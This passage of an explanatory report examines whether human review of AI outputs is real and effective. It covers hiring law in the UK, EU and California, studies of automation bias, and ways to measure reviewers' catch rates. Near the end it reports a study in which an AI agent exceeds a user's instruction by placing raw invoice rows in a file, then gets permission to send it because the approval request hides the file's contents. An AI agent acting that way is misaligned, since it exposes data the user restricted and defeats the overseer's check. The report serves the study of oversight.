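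Much of the dispute is about whether a person took part at all, so the case is unlikely to settle how good a review has to be. It does show why the ICO advises organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision, since a policy of human review can't show that anyone reviewed a particular driver's account.

### What the AI Act requires of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment software that filters or evaluates applicants.

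Article 14 covers what the developer must build. The system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risks, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
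- intervene or stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

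In the retailer's case, the developer would have to make it possible for a recruiter to open a red applicant's answers, see the known limits of the score and reverse the score. The retailer would have to provide a recruiter who knows how to do this and has permission to. If it gave that recruiter one afternoon to review 6,000 red applications, it would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

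These duties were due to apply to recruitment software from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a later date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which would normally include medical devices such as the haemorrhage detector.

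*EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, adds that recruitment systems already on the market by December 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private employer could therefore avoid the new duties for years by keeping an old version. Until those dates, the GDPR remains the main legal test of the employer's reviews.

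### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy agency has written its test into binding regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. Those rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

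Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology falls under the rules. The business must then notify people before using it, answer their requests for information about how it worked, and in many cases let them opt out.

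An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have brought California closer to the SCHUFA judgment. The agency dropped that part after businesses objected. A business can therefore fall outside California's rules when its reviewer analyses the relevant information and then relies heavily on the score.

### One rejection in three cities

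Suppose an applicant has a red score in each of the retailer's three cities. The recruiter still looks at each application for two seconds.

| Law | Does the glance count as human involvement? | What the retailer has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | No, under the ICO's draft criteria | Explain the rejection, consider the applicant's response, provide a human review on request and let the applicant contest the result | Since 5 February 2026 |
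| EU GDPR | Very probably not | Show that an exception allows the decision, and provide safeguards | Since 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act | The duties apply either way | Assign competent overseers with authority, monitor the system and inform applicants | From 2 December 2027, with exceptions for older systems |
| California's regulations | No | Give notice and information, and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies | By 1 January 2027 |

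The retailer has the most to lose in Berlin, where the GDPR may forbid the rejection altogether. It could argue that automation is necessary because it has so many applicants. EU regulators accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated shortlist before it can offer anyone a contract. The retailer has 10,000, so its case is arguable but not safe. Relying on consent would be unwise, since applicants may feel they can't refuse.

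In Los Angeles, the retailer may not have to offer an opt-out. The regulations make an exception for hiring if the business uses the technology only to assess how well someone would do the job, and if the technology does this without unlawful discrimination. The applicant would still be entitled to notice and information.

Now suppose the recruiter spends three minutes on each red application, reads the answers and CV, and sometimes overturns the score. This would probably count as human involvement in London and Los Angeles. In Berlin it would greatly strengthen the retailer's position, though heavy reliance on the score could still create legal risk after the SCHUFA ruling. The AI Act duties would stay the same. Reviewing 6,000 applications this way would take 300 hours in each city, or 40 working days of seven and a half hours.

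### The "decision support" label

The label "decision support" is attractive because, unless somebody checks, the retailer can use it after only glancing at each application. In London, glancing at all 6,000 red applications takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the retailer instead admits that the rejections are automated and 5 per cent of the applicants ask for a review, the 300 reviews take 100 hours at 20 minutes each, and the retailer also has to write the explanations. A real review of all 6,000 applications takes 300 hours.

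An employer may also call a product "decision support" in good faith, because the vendor sold it that way. The ICO noted that many developers hadn't designed or marketed their scores for making decisions, but employers were using them for that purpose. It now wants developers to review their designs and marketing. A busy hiring manager may still use the product to make decisions, even if the contract describes it as decision support.

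Such labels also affect official statistics. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of the large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It attributes the low figures to many organisations calling their systems "decision support", and takes this to mean that many keep some human involvement. But the ICO's recruitment report, published the same month, found that employers were often wrong about this. The survey may therefore measure how many businesses think they automate decisions rather than how many actually do.

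The UK reform makes it easier for employers to admit that their rejections are automated, because they can usually continue if they provide the safeguards, whereas in the EU they may have to stop. A critic could object that the reform shifts work to applicants, who have to notice a problem and ask for a review. Most wrong rejections might then go unchallenged, as with the health insurer's refusals.

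Under the AI Act, employers gain less from calling a decision human-reviewed. The Act exempts some listed systems from its high-risk category if they only do preparatory work or otherwise don't materially influence a decision, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Software that scores applicants' personalities profiles them, so it stays high-risk however it is marketed. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain significant decisions, even if a person made the final choice.

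### Proof that reviewers catch errors

Under these laws, whether a human review counts as real depends on whether the reviewer has authority, training and relevant information, and whether they actually looked at the case. These conditions make a useful review more likely, but a reviewer can meet them all and still miss most errors. None of the laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or explicitly requires an organisation to measure that share.

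Suppose the retailer's recruiters read all 6,000 red applications in one city, and the software has wrongly rejected 600 of those applicants. The recruiters reverse 30 of those wrongful rejections, a catch rate of 5 per cent. The records would still show that trained staff with full authority spent three minutes on every application.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring proof, because under Article 14 people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could argue that oversight that misses 95 per cent of errors isn't effective. A developer could argue that its duty is to make effective oversight possible, and that the retailer's reviewers used the system badly. Orrick reports that trouble with technical standards helped delay the high-risk rules. Those standards could still settle the dispute by specifying how to test reviewers together with the software.

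In a UK government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84 per cent of AI adopters said they checked automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. The figures don't show how many errors the checks found.

Under the ICO's draft, when people request a review of an automated decision, organisations should monitor the outcomes, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. For human involvement in the original decision, organisations should record how the person took part. But that involvement removes the applicant's right to request a review, so it arguably needs the stricter check.

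A legal minimum would be hard to apply because, as with a lender's refused applicants, nobody knows which of the 6,000 would have done well. A required catch rate would first need an agreed way to identify errors, and employers might choose one that makes the rate easy to meet. California's hiring exception avoids part of this difficulty by requiring that the technology works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, but this tests the software rather than the person reviewing it.

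A more modest rule could require organisations to test their reviewers and disclose the result, without setting a pass mark. Applicants and regulators could then see whether human review rescued 30 applicants or 500.

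## What a reviewer needs in order to judge an AI output

A recruiter who has full authority over a rejection, suitable training and three minutes to read the application can still fail to correct most of the software's mistakes. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a person can reliably reduce an AI system's risks only if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the job.

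### The four conditions

A reviewer has causal power if their actions can change what happens. The retailer's recruiter lacks it if the rejection email goes out before the review, or if a manager routinely ignores the recruiter's changes. Sterz and colleagues call choices that have no effect "pseudo-options" and compare them to a stop button that doesn't work. Reviewers may become less engaged when they have no real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

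Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it. The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. A recruiter who sees only a name and a red score has almost no such knowledge. One who can read the applicant's answers has more, but may still not know that the software gives low scores to people who leave a question blank.

Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can undermine it, and so can the design of the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, in which so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling that person to concentrate would not help much, because the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

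A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions software could meet the first three conditions and use those abilities to mark down applicants of colour. A more ordinary failure occurs when a reviewer's two roles conflict. If a recruiter must correct unfair scores but also invite only the strongest candidates, inviting someone with a low score may look like a failure to select the strongest.

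Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. So if the retailer hides applicants' answers from its recruiter, it loses a working check and has less reason to blame the recruiter for mistakes. The British regulator's draft criteria for a real review mainly cover power and knowledge and barely address attention or motives.

The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the task. They can help explain why a review failed, but predicting how many errors a reviewer will catch requires evidence from people reviewing real or simulated outputs.

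### What the call workers knew

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records about the family. The score estimates the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the child again. If the score for removal reaches 18, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

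Some of these scores were wrong, largely because a fault in the database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault, which nobody could ethically have introduced on purpose, to compare the scores workers saw with those the software would have shown with correct inputs.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The additional families they investigated often needed help. Among investigated families in this range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

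The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. This gap of nine percentage points is much smaller than the one for scores that were too low. Some investigations of wrongly labelled cases may have been justified, however, because the score covers only part of what matters.

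The workers had several advantages over the software. They had heard the call, which the software did not use. They could also open the county's data system, which still had the correct history that the software had counted as zero. They had time to read these records and had learned to interpret them before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these advantages, and they don't know whether workers hired later would do as well.

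The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. Someone who listens to a worrying call, reads the family's history and decides to investigate will correct a low score without thinking about the software. The main advantage of evidence that doesn't come from the AI is that a reviewer can reach the right decision without finding the fault in the AI's output, as someone who sees only that output would have to.

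More evidence helps only if the reviewer uses the right parts of it. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, describes research on 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations about releasing defendants before trial. Both these judges and those who did worse than the algorithm had information it lacked. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

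Reviewers also do better when they can check an answer against a document. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment if the case meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people reviewing these requirements with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. They had done worse than the assistant on every requirement when working alone, but with its help they did better than it on most of them. A reviewer can check the court file for a missing document, but can't look up whether a child will come to harm next year.

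### Expertise and training

Experienced reviewers are better at resisting wrong advice, but they still follow some of it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides what happens to the patient next. They also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

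| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column shows accuracy with good advice, not without advice, so part of the drop may be help that the readers lost rather than harm that the wrong suggestion caused. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023), but there were only five of them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that experts can follow bad advice, but not good evidence of how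 often they do so at work.

Experts did better in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. The inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when the AI raised false alarms on the same scans. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. This may be because the AI marked a particular blood vessel, which an expert could inspect, while a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole finding.

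Experts also reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its answer in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for senior residents and 80 per cent for junior residents. Of the 26 times professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right only 11 times.

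*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern among people judging how well tutors had responded to students. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. People without tutoring experience followed it more than experienced tutors did, which made them more accurate overall but also more likely to repeat its mistakes. An organisation that chose reviewers by average score would pick the novices, even though they were less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

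Many organisations try to prepare reviewers to judge AI output by training them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others.

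The course didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice. But Sánchez notes that there was no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the damage. A general course teaches doctors that AI makes mistakes, but not how to tell which of six recommendations is wrong. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people practised on a system's actual errors and became better at spotting them later. A hospital could apply this by showing radiologists the thin bleeds that its haemorrhage detector has missed.

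### Time

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers. That left less than 15 seconds per answer, including reading the sample solution. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer where the AI seemed likely to award points wrongly.

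The workshops collected people's experiences and ideas for better interfaces, so they can't show which method finds the most errors. But reviewers who are short of time will prioritize some cases, with or without a rule. The retailer's recruiter did this by reading the green applications and skimming the red ones, which left wrongly rejected applicants with the least protection.

Managers can choose the cases instead, for example with software that removes those unlikely to need review. Sterz and colleagues suggest this for hiring, where a tool could set aside evaluations that were obviously fair. This would leave reviewers more time for each remaining case, but nobody would see the errors in the cases the tool removed. If it removed every case where the AI was confident, it would hide the AI's confident mistakes. The reviewer therefore also needs a few cases chosen at random from those the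 software removed.

Very short deadlines deprive reviewers of the ability to intervene as well as knowledge. A reviewer who has only a fraction of a second to press a button may see the error and still be unable to stop it. Gaube and colleagues count available time among the organisational factors in oversight, so management is usually responsible for providing it.

### Judging before or after the AI

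A common proposal is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* explains the theory that an answer seen first has an advantage over the alternatives, which people may never think of. Reviewers who have already considered the case have other possibilities to compare with the AI's suggestion.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal with 48 participants. Eighteen were final-year medical students, although all 48 are described in the paper as physicians. Another 19 were residents, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using a visual display of the sound as an aid. Half of them saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half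 listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

The participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The researchers had edited its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60 per cent on the next ten, 50 per cent on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For those last ten, the sound and the display also came from different recordings, as another sign that the system had failed.

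The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. They didn't follow the AI blindly, since that would have scored zero in the last block, but guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50 per cent. Even in the first block, they did worse than the AI they were overseeing.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The group's average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

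Judging first brought no overall benefit. In the last block, the people who judged first did worse, with 52 per cent correct compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first did not become significantly less accurate as the AI declined, but their confidence in those answers fell. In the last three blocks, their initial answers were better than the ones they gave after seeing the AI's, so they had often been right and then changed their minds. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 per cent may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

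The experiment has clear limits. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Few real systems would go from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases. The mismatched displays also make the last block hard to interpret. Accounting for experience did not change the results, but the study included only 11 experienced doctors, so it is weak evidence of how a cardiologist would do.

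Other studies give more support to judging first. In an experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, those who judged first were less easily misled. According to the paper, however, people may become attached to their first answer and reject good advice. In the medical trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors' scores for decisions about what to do next were 14.9 per cent higher with AI as a second opinion than with conventional resources alone.

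Judging first may also take longer. In that trial, doctors spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they judged first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could have been due to chance. Six participants in the judge-first group had not followed the instructions. Without their cases, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the difference became statistically significant. A hospital that adopts this order should therefore allow about a minute and a half more per case and check that doctors judge first.

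These results conflict less if judging first and keeping that judgement are separate safeguards. In the heart-sound experiment, a correct first answer was lost as soon as the participant changed it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently and their judgements are then combined. This procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, even with explanations, except where people did no better than a coin flip. According to the paper, this is because people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and, overall, follow the advice too little.

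A hospital could store the radiologist's diagnosis before showing them the AI's, and send any disagreement to a second radiologist who has seen neither. The first radiologist could still read the AI's output, but deferring to it would no longer erase a correct diagnosis. This requires a second reading for each disagreement, and it doesn't help when the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake.

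### Uncertainty displays and explanations

A reviewer can't tell from an average accuracy figure which outputs to doubt, and the figure can become badly out of date, like the 96 per cent in the heart-sound experiment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested adding a warning for each case. In the study, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

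The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Such models may be good at spotting errors inserted by researchers, but they could make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and give a wrong diagnosis a green light. Before relying on this kind of display, a hospital should check how often the light is green when the recommendation is wrong.

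Explanations are supposed to help in another way, by letting reviewers check the AI's reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three forms. The table shows how the forms compared:

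| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

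The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where AI could make a difference, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

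The list of five diagnoses gives a clearer reason for caution, because it led radiologists to follow most of the wrong suggestions. It did so even though it resembles good medical practice, in which doctors consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so readers stop looking for others.

The tutoring experiment also found only modest gains from explanations. Written reasoning with highlighted passages helped somewhat, but highlighting alone had no significant effect. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction and don't reproduce how the model reached it. Such explanations can make an output more persuasive without making its errors easier to see.

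An explanation is more useful if it directs the reviewer to evidence outside the AI. A radiologist can check "Possible bleed along the left side, slice 14" against the scan, which could show that the AI is wrong, but "Bleeding is likely because the pattern is typical" gives the radiologist nothing to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that if the hotline software had displayed its inputs, workers might have noticed the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

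### The cost of disagreeing

Reviewers who know that an output is wrong may still accept it if disagreeing brings them more trouble than agreeing. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make people more attentive but can also discourage them from overriding the AI. If reviewers have to file a report only when they depart from the AI, someone who feels uneasy about an output but can't fully explain why has a reason to let it pass. The recruiting firm that required staff to justify disagreeing with the AI, but not agreeing with it, gave them a similar incentive to agree.

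Allegheny County imposed a burden of this kind by requiring a supervisor's approval, but only when workers wanted to leave a high-scoring case uninvestigated. Of the cases that correct inputs would have labelled mandatory, workers investigated 58 per cent before the software and 71 per cent afterwards. Some of this increase may have come from useful information in the score, and some from the trouble of asking a supervisor. The approval rule can't fully explain why workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, because their corrections of high scores were clearest in the top range, where the rule applied.

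Patients can also penalize a reviewer for overruling an AI's warning. In the online experiment *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants imagined receiving the result of a lung scan. When the radiologist considered the scan less worrying than the AI did, 48 per cent chose to follow the radiologist's recommendation, compared with 63 to 65 per cent when the radiologist agreed with the AI, was more worried, or worked without AI. Participants also gave the less worried radiologist the lowest rating. A radiologist may therefore lose patients' confidence by correctly dismissing a false alarm, but not by adding an unnecessary warning.

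Rewarding overrides would create the opposite problem. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may change outputs just to feel needed, and a bonus for each change would encourage this. It is better for accepting and overriding to take about the same effort. Sánchez reports a recommendation that doctors record a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's advice other than the fact that the AI gave it. Spending 20 seconds writing a reason for each of the retailer's 6,000 red applications would add about 33 hours of work, and many recruiters would soon be pasting in the same sentence.

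The retailer could instead pick 200 decisions at random and ask the recruiters for their reasons. Recruiters would then have to be ready to defend agreeing with the software as well as overriding it. Whoever reads the reasons should judge them by what the recruiter could have known at the time.

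## Testing whether the review catches errors

If the retailer's recruiters could give good reasons for all 200 sampled decisions, the retailer would know they had thought about those cases, but not how many of the software's mistakes they had let through. The approval rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers accept, is the easiest figure to collect, but on its own it is almost no help.

Suppose the software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 100 and approves the other 99 per cent. Someone who reads nothing and rejects one output in a hundred at random has the same approval rate but catches only about one error.

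### Errors removed and errors added

Three figures are enough to work out whether a review reduces errors: the AI's error rate (e), the catch rate (c) and the false override rate (f). If a benefits agency's software decides whether to pay or refuse each claim, for example, there are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong decision always corrects it and overriding a right one always creates an error.

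The software gets a share e of the claims wrong, and reviewers miss a share 1 − c of those. It gets the remaining 1 − e right, and reviewers spoil a share f of those. Together these give

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than e. Multiplying out the first term gives e − ec + (1 − e)f < e. Subtracting e from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < ec, which is the same as

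f / c < e / (1 − e)

The table applies this to 10,000 claims, with reviewers who wrongly change 2 per cent of correct outputs:

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 | 95.1% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 500 | 432 | 190 | 622 | 97.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 | 97.4% |

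Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors can have the same approval rate, 97.4 per cent, as reviewers who catch 13.6 per cent. In both cases, the agency would have made fewer mistakes without any review.

The inequality also gives a break-even point: e must exceed f / (c + f) for review to help. The software has to be wrong more than 3.2 per cent of the time if the catch rate is 60 per cent, and more than 12.8 per cent of the time if the catch rate is 13.6 per cent.

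A developer can therefore make a useful review harmful by improving the software. If the error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, and the better reviewers still catch errors and spoil correct outputs at the same rates, they go from removing a net 110 errors to adding a net 138. Their review would then help only if they spoiled fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct outputs.

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence of a problem until there is enough to justify stepping in. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious isn't enough to improve review, because someone who steps in on weaker evidence will usually catch more errors but also override more correct outputs. A reviewer who rejects everything catches 100 per cent of errors, so the catch rate means little without the false override rate.

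Real reviewers can do far better than those in the table. In the Moscow study of head scans, the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The radiologists caught nearly all of its errors and made at most about half a per cent of its correct outputs wrong. They were specialists who read the images themselves rather than just glancing at a score.

### Hours and harm

Reviewing 10,000 claims takes 1,000 hours at six minutes each and about 83 hours at thirty seconds each. In the best case in the table, the 1,000 hours of review would prevent 110 errors, or roughly nine hours per error. If the thirty-second review had a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the agency would save more than 900 hours but end up with 122 more errors than if it had used the software alone.

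The hours spent on review are easier to justify where errors are common. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft. At that speed, editing 10,000 notes would take 750 hours.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. In the last row of the table, reviewers correct 60 errors and add 198. The review is still worthwhile if a corrected error would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as an added one. When a programming agent asks permission to run a command, wrongly refusing a safe command may waste a minute, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a database. Even a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands could be worth having. In fraud cases, an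 added error can do more harm than a corrected one would have, because a reviewer who overrides a correct "no fraud" decision accuses an innocent person.

Reviewers can also have a high overall catch rate while missing many of the errors that matter most. Suppose a haemorrhage detector makes 500 errors, of which 450 are false alarms and 50 are missed bleeds. Radiologists who correct 405 of the false alarms and five of the missed bleeds have a catch rate of 82 per cent, but 45 bleeds still go unreported. The hospital should therefore measure the catch rate for each kind of error separately.

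### Planting errors

A log of overrides can't include the errors reviewers missed. The ICO's *Human review*, which sets out controls for organisations using AI, recommends keeping such a log, with the reason for each override. It also recommends a documented test plan with a sampling method, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance. Its optional measures include "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

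Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI had got worse.

The agency could have experts decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the earlier answers. This is the best way to estimate the software's error rate, but using it to test reviewers takes a lot of work when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the experts would have to redo about 5,000 claims to find 50 of the software's errors.

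Planting errors takes much less work. The agency picks 50 claims whose correct answer it knows, attaches a wrong output to each and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. Once a reviewer has decided, the system removes the planted claim so that no real claimant is harmed.

If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

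1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

so the true rate is probably between 46 and 74 per cent. Halving the margin would take 200 planted errors. If five reviewers share the 50, each sees only ten, and someone who catches six of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The test can judge the team, but it would be unfair to discipline one person on the result.

Measuring the false override rate requires a larger sample of claims with correct outputs. If reviewers wrongly override two out of 100 correct outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. If they wrongly override 20 out of 1,000, it is roughly between 1 and 3 per cent. When the AI's error rate is 1 per cent and reviewers catch 60 per cent of its errors, the review adds more errors than it removes if the false override rate is above 0.6 per cent. Only the larger of these two samples could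 show that the rate is above that level.

Many airports already test baggage screeners with planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the images of real passengers' bags. Screeners at the airport studied found 88 per cent of the added weapons. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum score and let them return only after they pass a test.

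The planted images are not always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and estimated that 34 per cent had a visible fault or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. If screeners can recognise fakes, their scores will be too high, and they may learn to look for faulty images instead of weapons. The agency can reduce this risk by planting errors its software has actually made.

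People also find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Airports plant fake threats partly to counter this. A benefits agency that plants many errors for one week may therefore measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers achieve the rest of the year. Planting errors all year may improve the review as well as measure it.

### Doctors and volunteers under test

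The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90 per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

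According to the medical reference service epocrates, the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed about two-thirds of the errors, they must have edited some drafts and still left the error in. The experiment used only four different errors, so another four might have given a quite different catch rate.

Reviewers can't detect some errors from what they are shown. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

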